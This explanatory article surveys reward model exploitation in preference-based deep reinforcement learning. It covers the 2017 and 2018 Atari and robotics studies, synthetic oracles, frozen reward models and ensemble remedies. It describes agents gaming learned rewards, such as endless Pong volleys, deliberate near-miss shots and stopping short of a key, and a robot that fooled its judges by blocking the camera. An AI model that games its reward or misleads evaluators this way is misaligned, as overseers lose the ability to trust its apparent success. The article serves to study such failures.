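# Reward model exploitation in deep reinforcement learning from preferences before language models

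## How does an agent learn from preferences, and what does exploitation mean?

Reward model exploitation is a failure in machine learning in which a program earns a high score from a learned model of people's preferences by doing something those people never wanted. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind ran into it in 2017 and 2018 while training programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots. They showed people pairs of short video clips, asked which clip was better, and trained a neural network to predict the answers. They then used this network, rather than a written goal, to score the programs.

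In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At every time step, the agent receives an observation, such as the last four frames of a game, and chooses an action, and the environment returns a number called the reward. The agent chooses actions using its policy, here a neural network, which training adjusts to increase total reward. In an Atari game the score can serve as the reward, but for most things people want done, no such number exists. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. It is unclear how to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensors, and a rough substitute will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted.

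Their experiments used two standard test beds. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced the first, an interface to hundreds of Atari 2600 games designed to challenge human players. The researchers chose seven of these games. The second was MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where they used eight robot tasks that ranged from keeping a pendulum upright to making a jointed body run. All these tasks already had a reward, which the researchers could hide from the agent and still use to grade the result. A reward used this way is called the true reward. On Atari, they also blacked out the part of the screen that shows the score.

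### Origins before 2017

Agents were already learning from rankings in 2011. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) tested the approach on a robot in a maze and on two interacting robots. The intended use was swarm robotics, where an expert can't write a reward for an individual robot or demonstrate what it should do, but can tell a better run from a worse one. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) aimed to reduce the number of rankings the expert had to give. The agent demonstrates a whole run, the expert ranks it against the best run so far, and the agent updates its estimate of the expert's preferences and picks a new policy to try. The estimate was just a weighted sum of the fractions of time the agent spent in each of a set of sensor-and-motor states. The method was tested on two small problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing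 drug doses for a simulated cancer patient, with a short program acting as the expert. After about fifteen rankings, the agent performed about as well as a method that had started from an expert's demonstration.

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (also 2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli asked for comparisons between pairs of snippets instead of whole runs. Both snippets began in the same state and usually lasted about ten time steps. The researchers inferred a target policy from the answers, assuming that the expert prefers the snippet closer to what that policy would have done. They tested this on four benchmark problems, the hardest of which was balancing a bicycle, and a program again answered the questions.

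Christiano and colleagues said their method followed the same basic approach as Akrour's and asked questions much like Wilson's. Their contribution was to scale it up to robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and to raw game screens. They used deep networks where the earlier work had used linear functions of features, let the two clips start from different situations, and took most of their answers from contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. By asking about clips instead of whole runs, they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour for less than ten times the human effort. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits the 2017 paper with popularising the procedure that later became standard for language models.

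### The 2017 training loop

The method uses two networks, a policy and a reward model. The reward model predicts a numerical reward from the agent's observations and actions. Training repeats a cycle of four steps.

1. The policy plays the game or drives the robot, and the program records what happens. At the outset the policy's weights are random and so is its behaviour. On Atari the first 500 comparisons come from this flailing.
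2. The program cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the recordings and sends them to a judge. The judge can pick either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell", in which case the program throws the pair away. Contractors took three to five seconds over an average pair.
3. The reward model trains on the stored preference labels until its predicted rewards agree with them as well as they can.
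4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy, with predicted reward standing where the game score would normally stand.

These steps run in parallel. The policy keeps playing while the judge labels recordings, the reward model trains on the labels, and the updated reward model weights are sent to the policy. Because the reward changes as the policy learns, Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy directly towards better-rewarded actions and cope well with a changing reward. On Atari, they trained the reward model only on the latest 3,000 labels so that clips of new behaviour would carry enough weight. Collecting labels and retraining the reward model while the policy trains is called online updating. A reward model that no longer receives updates is called frozen.

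Step 3 needs a rule that connects rewards, which are numbers, to labels, which are choices. Write $\hat R_1$ for the sum of predicted reward over all the time steps of clip 1, and $\hat R_2$ for the same sum over clip 2. The predicted probability that the judge prefers clip 1 is

$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R_1 - \hat R_2)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and turns paired comparisons into scores. The probability that clip 1 is preferred depends only on the gap between the two clips' sums. It is 0.5 when the sums are equal and approaches 1 as clip 1's lead grows. Chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' Elo points gives the odds that one beats the other.

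Training then adjusts the reward model to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the judge's actual choices had low predicted probability:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left( \mu_1 \log \hat P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log \hat P(2 \succ 1) \right)$$

The sum runs over all labelled pairs. If the judge chose clip 1, $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$; for a tie, both are one half.

Suppose the predicted rewards in clip 1 add up to 1.2 and those in clip 2 to 0.2. The gap is 1, so the formula gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73, that the judge prefers clip 1. If the judge picks clip 1, the loss for this pair is 0.31. If the judge picks clip 2, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap and eventually reverses it.

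Christiano and colleagues modified this formula by assuming a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, because people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate even when the right answer is obvious. The probability in the example becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.71. The change matters little here, but it matters much more when the two predicted rewards are far apart. With a gap of 10, a single mistaken label would produce a loss of about 10 under the original formula, and the reward model would change a lot to fit it. Under the modified formula, no choice has a probability below 0.05, so the loss on any one label is at most about 3.

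The formula assumes that judges compare the total reward *inside* the clips. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubt that people do this. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding at a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened in it yet, but most people would pick the second. In a delivery game on a grid, Knox and colleagues found that a formula based on how far each clip departs from the best available decisions predicted human choices better than summed reward did. The 2017 instructions to contractors may have helped by asking for judgments that fit the summed-reward assumption: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip."

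### What the loop achieved

In the best-known result, the researchers taught the simulated Hopper robot to backflip, a task with no ready-made reward, with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. The agent learned to flip, land upright and repeat. Since no true reward exists for a backflip, the evidence of success is the video. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience during training, and a reward that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand also produced a backflip, but a much less elegant one. With 800 comparisons, they trained the Half-Cheetah robot to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, they trained an agent to keep level with the other cars in Enduro, a racing game whose score rewards overtaking. The researchers supplied all these labels themselves, so the results show what a judge who knows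 the system well can do.

Learning from preferences often worked, even though agents could exploit the reward model. On the robotics tasks that had a true reward, agents trained with 700 human labels did nearly as well as agents trained directly on that reward. Results on Atari were more mixed. In Enduro, the agent trained on human judgements beat the one trained on the score, because the judges gave credit for any progress towards passing a car. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human judgements never cleared the first level. Each of these results with human labels comes from a single run. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost only about $25 for computing and $36 for labour at the US minimum wage.

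### What comparisons leave undetermined

The loss depends only on differences between the summed predicted rewards of labelled clips, so quite different reward models can fit the same labels equally well.

Reward models that fit the same comparisons can differ in scale. If a judge never errs, doubling every predicted reward still leaves the better clip of each pair ahead. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that no number of error-free comparisons can fix the scale. If the judge instead errs at exactly the rate that the Bradley–Terry formula gives, and labels are unlimited, the frequency of wrong choices reveals how far apart two clips are, which fixes the scale. Real judges do not err to a formula, and a few thousand labels are far from unlimited. Christiano and colleagues rescaled predicted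 reward to a fixed spread. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) did the same when they extended the method on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, and noted that deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the size of rewards. The choice of scale can make training unstable, but it does not change which behaviour earns the most reward.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which policy is best. Adding 0.1 to each predicted reward raises the total of every 25-step clip by 2.5, so the difference between any two clips stays the same, and comparisons between them fit both reward functions equally well. Knox and colleagues explain that the added constant is harmless if all episodes have the same length but can be ruinous otherwise. In a maze where the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the exit, a direct route of 10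 steps totals −10 and a wandering route of 100 steps totals −100. With 2 points added to every step, the totals become +10 and +100, and the best policy is never to leave.

The Atari and robot experiments avoided this problem because Christiano and colleagues had removed variable-length episodes. The agent got no signal when it lost a life, and an episode continued after a robot fell over, with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. Their stated reason was different. If an episode ends when the robot falls, the agent gets information about the task that did not come from a judge. Knox and colleagues suspect that the problem with constants is part of why removing variable-length episodes became common.

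Finally, labels cannot settle the value of behaviour that appears in no clip, because such behaviour does not enter the loss. A full Atari run lasted 50 million time steps, and 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover about half of one per cent of that. The reward model still outputs a reward for every screen the agent reaches. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues conclude that when a reward learned in one environment is used in another with very different states, its values there depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, meaning the way it extrapolates by default. Much the same should hold when a policy reaches a part of a game that no judge has seen.

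### Exploitation, and the failures that resemble it

Training moves the policy towards behaviour with higher predicted reward, which makes gaps in the labels more damaging than they would be if the agent's behaviour stayed the same. The policy avoids unseen behaviour that the reward model undervalues, so the error goes unnoticed, but it moves towards behaviour that the model overvalues. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) gives this explanation for the strange behaviour seen when feedback stopped early. The reward model sometimes overestimated the reward in situations on which it had no feedback, and the agent learned to seek those situations out.

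Exploitation means raising predicted reward through behaviour that leaves true reward unchanged or lowers it. Ibarz and colleagues observed its plainest form when they trained agents with frozen reward models, and predicted reward rose while the game score fell sharply.

Exploitation of a reward model is a form of reward hacking, a broader term that also covers rewards people write by hand. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a substitute reward "unhackable" if raising it can never lower the true reward. They proved that, across all possible policies, including those that act partly at random, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, and therefore useless. We therefore learn very little about a given reward model from knowing that it could be exploited. Experiments can show whether training actually leads to exploitation.

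*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking relative to a base policy. The substitute reward must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs if optimising the substitute leaves the agent with less true reward than the base policy had. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) still uses this criterion, which reflects how a reward model can be reliable on familiar behaviour but fail elsewhere. But an agent that starts from random play only has to match random play to pass, so its score could stall at a mediocre level while its predicted reward kept climbing, and this would not count as hacking. The looser definition suits the Atari experiments better.

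An agent can score poorly without exploiting the reward model, because its policy may fail to maximise predicted reward. In Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely passes a car, so it learns slowly even from the true score. In this case predicted reward stays low too, and more labels may help little; the agent needs better exploration or a better learning algorithm.

When predicted reward is high but true reward is low, the next step is to show the behaviour to the judge. If the judge rejects it, the reward model does not match what the judge wants, and the rejection is a useful label. But the judge may approve because they are wrong about what happened. OpenAI reported a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping. That reward model had learned the judge's opinion correctly, and more labels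 from the same camera angle would only have reinforced the mistake.

Ibarz and colleagues add that an agent may also score low because the judge wants something the game does not count. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human judge marked down clips in which the character died, although dying costs no points. An agent that learns to be careful has then done what the judge wanted, and the score is the wrong measure of its success. When the judges are people, this is hard to distinguish from mislabelling. Using a program that always prefers the clip with more points rules out both explanations, so a low score must come from the policy or the reward model.

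## What did using the game score as the judge make possible?

Christiano and colleagues used the term "synthetic oracle" for a program that stands in for a human judge. The agent never sees the game score, but the game still computes it at every step, so the oracle can add up the points in each clip. It picks the clip with the larger sum and reports a tie when the sums are equal. If the agent earns 30 points in one clip and 10 in the other, the reward model receives the same label as if a contractor had chosen the first clip. It doesn't receive the sums, and the rest of the training loop stays the same.

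Ibarz and colleagues concede that judging by the game score gives the agent indirect access to the true reward, but only to a small extent. Their largest set of labels, 6,800 pairs, covered at most 340,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, which is less than 1%.

### Why most runs used the oracle

One benefit of using the game score as the judge was that it saved human labelling time. Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine games, with and without recordings of an expert player to imitate, and gave each agent between 1,133 and 6,800 labels. Their three main set-ups, with four label budgets and three runs of each combination, required over a million labels in total. At their estimated rate of 750 labels an hour, a person would have needed about 1,400 hours to provide them. In an independent reproduction of the 2017 method, the programmer used synthetic labels for Pong and human labels only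 for Enduro. The first 500 Enduro labels took about an hour, and labelling speed was the main bottleneck.

The oracle also made experiments easier to repeat. It labels pairs immediately and always gives the same pair the same label, whereas contractors were not always available. In the 2017 experiments, the Hopper robot's progress was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule. Christiano and colleagues could average their synthetic results over five runs on the robotics tasks and three on Atari, while each human result came from a single run. They also used only synthetic labels when they removed parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered, so differences in the results could not be due to a change in the judge.

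Finally, researchers can use the score that produces the labels to measure the agent's performance too. The guide to *rl-teacher*, a software package that implements the 2017 method, has users train first on the true reward, then on synthetic labels, and then on their own judgements. If the agent learns from the true reward but not from the synthetic labels, the problem is probably in the learned reward.

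Researchers kept using the true reward as the judge after the Atari experiments. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for this kind of learning, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) describe relying on real people for evaluation as prohibitive. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that many studies test new algorithms with simulated feedback. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the labels still came from the true reward on all but one of the simulated datasets.

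### Keeping the score from leaking

These experiments mean little if the agent can work out the goal without the labels. The score display was the most obvious problem, since a reward model could learn to read the digits and ignore the gameplay. Christiano and colleagues hid the score in every game, as well as the count of remaining enemy ships in Beamrider and the speedometer in Enduro. Enduro awards points at a rate proportional to the car's speed, so its speedometer nearly displays the reward.

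Ibarz and colleagues once blacked out a slightly different area of the screen in the expert's recordings than in the agent's own frames. The agent's scores fell to zero in the games that depended most on the recordings.

The end of a game can also guide the agent without any labels, though less obviously. If the reward model happens to give positive reward at every step, the agent will learn to stay alive, whatever the judge prefers. Both teams therefore withheld the signals for a lost life and for the end of a game. The game still restarted, but the agent experienced one continuous episode. To give the agent a reason to avoid losing, the researchers had the oracle count the end of a game as a penalty, except in Pong. The agent could learn about this penalty only through the labels.

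On the robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues also removed the built-in penalty for large torques, the turning forces at the joints, because the human judges would otherwise have been graded partly on something they couldn't see in the videos.

Later work suggests that this care was worthwhile. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, 2023) examined tasks in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. It found that a trivial reward function was enough to produce a good policy on many of them, so success on those tasks is not evidence that a reward model has learned anything.

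### How human labels compared

On the robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues compared 700 human labels with 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic ones. The human labels ranged from half as efficient as the synthetic labels to equally efficient.

The exception was Ant, a walking robot, where human labels did significantly better. The researchers had told the contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this helped it learn to walk. The task's own reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less. Human labels seem to have done better here because the contractors had a better goal to judge by, not because they judged more accurately.

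Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 human labels per Atari game. In most games these did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 synthetic labels. They suggest three causes for the shortfall: mistakes, disagreement between contractors, and an uneven pace of work that left labels concentrated in narrow parts of the game. Better judges wouldn't fix the last, because it is a scheduling problem. In Q\*bert, they think the short clips were hard to follow. Leike and colleagues wrote that the system "failed to work at all" on Q\*bert and Breakout.

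Human labels clearly outperformed synthetic labels in Enduro, but this advantage depended on the learning algorithm. Ibarz and colleagues report that, with synthetic labels and no expert recordings, the 2017 algorithm scored 0 while their own reached 1,600. Human encouragement had made up for the 2017 algorithm's poor exploration, and an algorithm that explored better could manage without it.

In the 2018 experiments, contractors supplied either 3,400 or 6,800 labels per game, and the agents also had expert recordings to imitate. Human labels worked better than synthetic ones only in Beamrider. The two worked about equally well in most games, but human labels were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. This was largely because the contractors rewarded or punished things that the game does not count. In Pong, a small number of synthetic labels was enough, but agents trained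 on human labels improved significantly with more of them.

This gap cannot be attributed entirely to bad judgement. Each human result again comes from a single run. Human labels also arrived only about every six hours, after some twelve rounds of training, while the oracle labelled new clips after every round. The reward model trained on human labels therefore always learned from older behaviour, which may explain some of its disadvantage.

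Human labels did better in later comparisons with synthetic ones. In *Uni-RLHF* (2024), crowd-sourced labels were competitive with synthetic labels in most environments. In *MENTOR* (2024), human and synthetic labels disagreed on 10% to 20% of comparisons, yet agents learned at similar speeds from both. However, some human labels are not independent of the true reward. For *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of a robot opening a window, with each clip's total reward displayed above it as a "soft reference".

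### What the oracle hides

The oracle compares clips by their game score, so its synthetic labels contain no perceptual errors. In Q\*bert, where the player changes the colour of tiles by hopping on them, Ibarz and colleagues found that reward models trained on human labels missed fine distinctions over short stretches, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, while models trained on synthetic labels captured them. Over 1,000 steps, both kinds of model tracked the score well.

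Labels based on the game score can be too precise. In Enduro, two nearly identical clips often differ by a single point, and the oracle labels one as better where a person would probably call a tie. The reward model failed to predict many of these labels, but it did learn about important events such as crashes, and the agent played well.

In games with sparse scores, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent can go a long time without earning a point, so many pairs of clips contain no points and the oracle reports a tie. A tie pushes the reward model to give both clips the same total, but it doesn't show which clip came closer to a reward, as a person's judgment might. Without expert recordings, agents made no progress in either game from synthetic preferences.

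The oracle's labels also leave out the size of a difference in score. Comparing 10 points with 11 gives the same label as comparing 10 with 100. According to Ibarz and colleagues, the reward model can learn the difference only if its training data happen to include pairs that link the two scores through values in between.

Knox and colleagues give an example in which this loss can lead an agent to the wrong decision. The agent can take a safe action worth 0, or a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize is 9 instead, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and the agent should take the safe action. In both cases, an error-free judge who compares outcomes ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, so the agent can't learn which action is better from these labels, however many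 it gets.

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) lists three differences between an oracle and a person: the form of the labels, how many labels a person can provide, and random noise. Researchers can make an oracle more like a person by simulating all three, but it is harder to simulate a judge who wants something other than the score.

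Seaquest shows how widely the learned reward and the game score can diverge. The player steers a submarine, shoots fish and enemy submarines, rescues divers, and must surface before the air runs out. In 2017, contractors were told that running out of air was "very bad". Yet in the 2018 experiments the agent did not learn to resurface in any set-up. With synthetic labels and expert recordings, it averaged about 500 points, while the same algorithm trained on the true reward averaged 12,400.

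Ibarz and colleagues trace this partly to their removal of episode boundaries, a precaution against leaks. Without the boundaries, the agent received only the small penalty for ending a game when it ran out of air, and the extra time spent shooting enemies made up for that. The labels also didn't convey how much more valuable it was to bring a full load of divers to the surface than to shoot enemies. The first problem came from the goal the researchers gave the oracle, and the second from the limits of what comparisons can express. Neither required the agent to find a strange loophole in the reward model, although anyone watching would have said it was playing badly.

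With an oracle, researchers can test whether an agent exploits a reward model relative to a known target. They can't tell whether a person would have been satisfied, partly because people do not judge clips by the oracle's rule, which compares summed reward. Knox and colleagues tested that rule on 1,812 human preferences from their delivery game, using the same loss that trains reward models. Treating every choice as a coin toss gave a loss of 0.69. Summed reward lowered it only to 0.62, while their decision-based formula lowered it to 0.57.

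An oracle also needs an existing score. Preference learning is meant for goals without one, such as the backflip, and for those a person still has to watch the clips.

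## What happens when the reward model is frozen?

Researchers have frozen reward models at two points in training. In some experiments, they collect all the preference labels before the agent has learned anything, train the reward model on those labels, and then train the agent with no further feedback. In others, they first complete an ordinary run, updating the reward model as the agent learns, and then use the finished reward model to train a new agent from scratch.

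*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for agents that learn from people's feedback, correctly cites the 2017 and 2018 experiments together as cases in which agents exploited frozen reward models. But the two reward models had been trained very differently. The 2017 model had been trained only on the behavior of an untrained agent, so it is not surprising that it misjudged better play. The 2018 model had received labels at every stage of learning, and the agent that trained alongside it had played well.

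### Collecting every label at the start

Christiano and colleagues ran the early-label test as one of six variations on their method. In their standard set-up, a quarter of the labels in the robotics tasks and 500 of the 5,500 in the Atari games cover random behaviour. The rest arrive while the agent learns, quickly at first and then more slowly. The researchers chose this schedule as a compromise, because the agent needs a decent reward model from the start but also needs fresh labels when it reaches new situations. In the early-label test, they collected all the labels at the start, 700 for each robotics task and 5,000 for each Atari game. The synthetic oracle supplied the labels, and the results are averages over five runs in robotics and three in Atari.

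The agents trained with early labels only did poorly. In Pong, a table-tennis game in which each side scores by getting the ball past the other's paddle, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. This led to extremely long volleys that kept repeating the same sequence of events.

In the fuller version of their paper, Christiano and colleagues attribute this to a shift in the situations the agent visits. As the agent improves, it reaches parts of the game it never saw at the start, and the early labels carry no information about them. The reward model therefore captured only part of the true reward, and an agent that maximises only that part can behave in ways the true reward does not favour.

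The missing part of Pong was probably scoring. A random player misses most balls and almost never gets one past the opponent. When the oracle compares two clips of such play, they usually differ because the agent conceded a point in one of them. The reward model can therefore learn that conceding is bad, but it gets hardly any examples showing that scoring is good. An agent trained on this reward has no reason to aim past the opponent. It may even have a slight reason not to, since winning a point leads to a new serve and another chance to miss.

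Leike and colleagues describe the same behaviour slightly differently. In their account, the agent had found that hitting the ball back and forth was better than winning or losing a point, because the reward model overestimated the reward in situations without feedback. A long rally would be one of those situations, since random players don't produce them. The two explanations are compatible, because a reward model can fail to account for winning and also overestimate the reward for rallying. The researchers published no measurements that would separate the two errors.

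The cause was probably that the early-label agents had labels only on bad play, not that they had too few. They had 5,000, and in the main experiments 3,300 synthetic labels spread over training brought the Pong agent close to the level of an agent trained on the game score.

The endless volley is also a fairly mild failure. The agent went from losing nearly every point, as a random Pong player does, to conceding none, so its true reward rose a long way before it stalled. The early-label test shows that a reward model trained on random play can improve an agent up to a point, after which the agent stops improving. Finding out whether a reward model with labels from the whole of training would do better required a different experiment.

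### Training a new agent on a finished reward model

Ibarz and colleagues ran the retraining test on all nine of their games. Each original run lasted 50 million steps, in 500 rounds of 100,000, and used the full budget of 6,800 labels. The reward model stayed fixed within a round and trained on the accumulated labels between rounds. The researchers then froze the final reward model from the run in which the agent did best and trained a new agent on it for another 50 million steps.

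The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agents trained with online updating, although its task should have been easier. It had a fully trained reward model from its first step, and its reward never changed. The original agent began with a reward model trained on only the initial batch of labels, and its reward changed after every round. Ibarz and colleagues found the result somewhat reassuring. Training the agent and reward model together could have been a handicap, since each has to keep adjusting to the other, but the result suggests that it isn't.

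In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, however, the new agents did much worse. As they trained, the predicted reward increased dramatically while the game score plummeted. The researchers had picked the reward model from their best run, so a poor original run can't explain this. If anything, that choice should have made the frozen reward models look better.

The published curves show one run for each of the three games, so they illustrate what a collapse looks like but not how often one happens or how much its timing varies between runs. Freezing a finished reward model caused a collapse in these three games but did little harm in the other six.

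Pong was among the games without a collapse, in contrast to the endless volleys of 2017. The comparison is imperfect because the two teams used different learning algorithms, and Ibarz and colleagues gave most of their agents recordings of an expert player. But the difference would be expected if the 2017 problem arose because the labels contained almost no won points, since by the end of an ordinary run the reward model has been trained on many of them.

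### Near misses

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, maintains a public list of systems that satisfy the literal objective without achieving its purpose. DeepMind (2020) calls this specification gaming, and the list held around 60 examples at the time. The list's introduction, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, limits it to behaviour that is clearly a hack rather than just a poor solution. A published copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has four entries labelled "reward modeling", all credited to Jan Leike, who worked on both Atari studies. One is the Pong volley, and the other three describe what the agents did in the games that collapsed, with links to the researchers' videos.

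In Hero, the player flies through a mine and shoots the creatures in the way. The reward model rewarded actions that looked like shooting a spider, and the agent learned to fire shots that narrowly missed. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a pyramid and earns the first points by picking up a key. The reward model gave the reward too early, when the agent seemed about to reach the key, and the agent learned to make that movement without taking the key. In Private Eye, the player is a detective, and the agent collected predicted reward for actions that only seemed to lead to capturing a suspect.

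All of these are near misses of an event that actually earns points. Ibarz and colleagues attribute them to timing. They found that learned reward matched true reward less closely over stretches of 25 steps than over stretches of 1,000. In their view, this makes a reward model exploitable in any game where an agent can benefit from slightly mistimed reward.

Suppose, for example, that shooting a spider is worth 1 point, but the reward model gives a reward of 1 when the agent takes aim, because aiming reliably came before the points in the labelled clips. As long as every aimed shot hits, predicted reward and score match over any long stretch of play. But an agent that aims and misses ten times gets a predicted reward of 10 and a score of 0.

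A miss also leaves the spider alive, and an agent that stops short of the key can approach it again, whereas success would use up the opportunity. Repeated near misses would explain how predicted reward could climb so far. They would also explain why the score fell instead of levelling off, since the agent isn't scoring while it repeats them.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* connects exploits like these to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a neural network give a wrong answer. Researchers who construct adversarial examples can usually change any pixel, but a game-playing agent can only produce misleading screens by playing, which rules out most of the images that might fool its reward model. The agent could still easily produce near misses, and without new labels the reward model couldn't learn that they were worthless.

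### Did the new agents learn from an expert?

Ibarz and colleagues gave most of their original agents recordings of an expert. The policy learned to imitate the expert before it earned any reward. The expert's moves then stayed permanently in the store of experience the agent learned from, and an extra term in the training loss pushed the value of the expert's move above that of every alternative.

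It is unclear whether the new agents in the retraining test had this help. The researchers write only that they trained an agent "from scratch", which could mean that it had no recordings or only that its network started with fresh weights.

The second reading is more likely, because imitation is built into their training procedure and they don't mention removing it. The results also point that way. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents without expert recordings had made no progress from preferences. The new agents' scores plummeted in those games, so they must first have been playing reasonably well, and the recordings are the obvious explanation. This is an inference from the procedure and the scores, though, and the paper does not settle it.

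If the new agents had no recordings, they differed from the original agents in lacking the expert's help as well as in having a frozen reward model, and some of the gap in final scores would come from that lack. The reward model would also have been at a disadvantage from the first step, because it had never seen a label on purely random play. In the runs with recordings, even the earliest labelled clips came from a policy that had already imitated the expert. Missing recordings still wouldn't explain why predicted reward rose as the score fell.

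If the new agents did have recordings, the result is more worrying, because they would have started out imitating an expert, trained on the expert's moves throughout, and still drifted into near misses. A likely reason is that the extra term in the loss applies only to situations in the recordings. The recordings for the three games that collapsed contain about 11,000 to 33,000 moves per game, while the agent played for 50 million steps. In a situation the expert never got into, such as standing beside a spider after the fifth deliberate miss, the recordings don't favour any particular move.

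### Better original agents, worse new ones

Ibarz and colleagues covered the retraining test in about half a page. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) focuses on the test and examines which conditions reduce or worsen the failures.

Their main experiment used Half-Cheetah, a simulated robot that earns reward for running forward quickly, minus a small penalty for effort. For each reward model, they collected 2,000 synthetic labels in 50 rounds. Their oracle was less strict than the ones in the Atari studies because it drew each label at random, with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula. It therefore sometimes labeled the worse clip as better, especially when the two clips had similar rewards.

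The researchers then varied only how long the original agent trained between rounds of labelling, from 20,000 steps per round (1 million in total) to 160,000 (8 million in total). The number of labels stayed the same. For each training length, they trained ten reward models, froze them, and trained five new agents on each, for a total of 50 new agents. The new agents used the same learning algorithm and settings as the original ones.

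The original agents did better with more training, but the new agents did worse. The new agents performed worst when trained with the reward models from the most successful original runs.

McKinney and colleagues looked to the labels for an explanation. With 8 million steps, the original agent soon runs well, so nearly all the clips that reach the oracle show good running. With 1 million steps, it improves slowly, and the clips cover bad, middling and good running more evenly. They suspect that the reward model from the longer run overfits to good running. It has few labels for the behavior between flailing and running, which a new agent has to get through first.

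This is a hypothesis based on comparing example sets of labels from the two extremes. The researchers didn't test it, for example by adding clips of bad running to the longer runs. It also describes a different failure from the one in Hero. A reward model that gives a new agent poor guidance can leave it stuck with both low predicted reward and low true reward, in which case the agent hasn't exploited anything. McKinney and colleagues report true reward in the new agents' learning curves, which isn't enough to tell whether an agent is stuck or has found a loophole.

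It is also unclear whether the same explanation fits the Atari collapses. Labels arrived at a constant rate in Half-Cheetah, whereas Ibarz and colleagues collected more of theirs early in training. Roughly half of the labels after the initial batch came in the first 12 million of the 50 million steps, and the reward model kept training on all of them to the end. Three games collapsed even though early play was well represented among the labels.

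In the 2023 experiments, too, training the original agent for longer didn't always hurt the new agents. McKinney and colleagues repeated the comparison in a 10-by-10 grid, where the agent starts in one corner and earns a reward for reaching another. There the longer training did no harm, and the new agents did slightly better than the original ones.

The reward models themselves did seem to get worse. The researchers measured how far each one was from the true reward using EPIC distance, which ignores differences that can't affect the best policy, such as scale. The distance grew after 400,000 training steps, but the new agents didn't behave any worse. They suggest that partial failure is unlikely in such a small world, where the original agent either finds the best policy under its reward model or explores too little to learn anything.

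### Averaging several reward models

In a larger grid world, McKinney and colleagues found a clear case of exploitation and a simple change that removed it. A wall with a gap two cells wide divides the 20-by-20 grid into an inside half and an outside half, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The reward model is a small neural network that takes the agent's current cell as input, so the researchers could map its output across the grid to see what it had learned.

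With a single reward model, the new agents' performance varied widely. Some did substantially better than the original agents, and almost as many did substantially worse, with a true reward near zero. The researchers computed a near-optimal policy for the frozen reward model directly instead of training the new agents by trial and error, so the failures come from the reward model rather than from poor exploration.

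The maps show that the reward model predicted far too much reward for some cells in the outside half. McKinney and colleagues call these errors "reward delusions". The original agent spent most of its time inside, so the labels gave little information about the outside half, and the model's output there was mostly guesswork. A delusion does damage only when its predicted reward is higher than that of every familiar cell, because the best policy under the frozen reward model is then to walk out through the gap and stay on the cell with the delusion.

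The researchers then trained five reward models instead of one, each on its own random resample of the labels. They put the outputs on a common scale and used the average as the reward. Every new agent now did at least as well as the original agent it was paired with. The original agents' performance hardly changed, so their results alone would not have shown the benefit of averaging.

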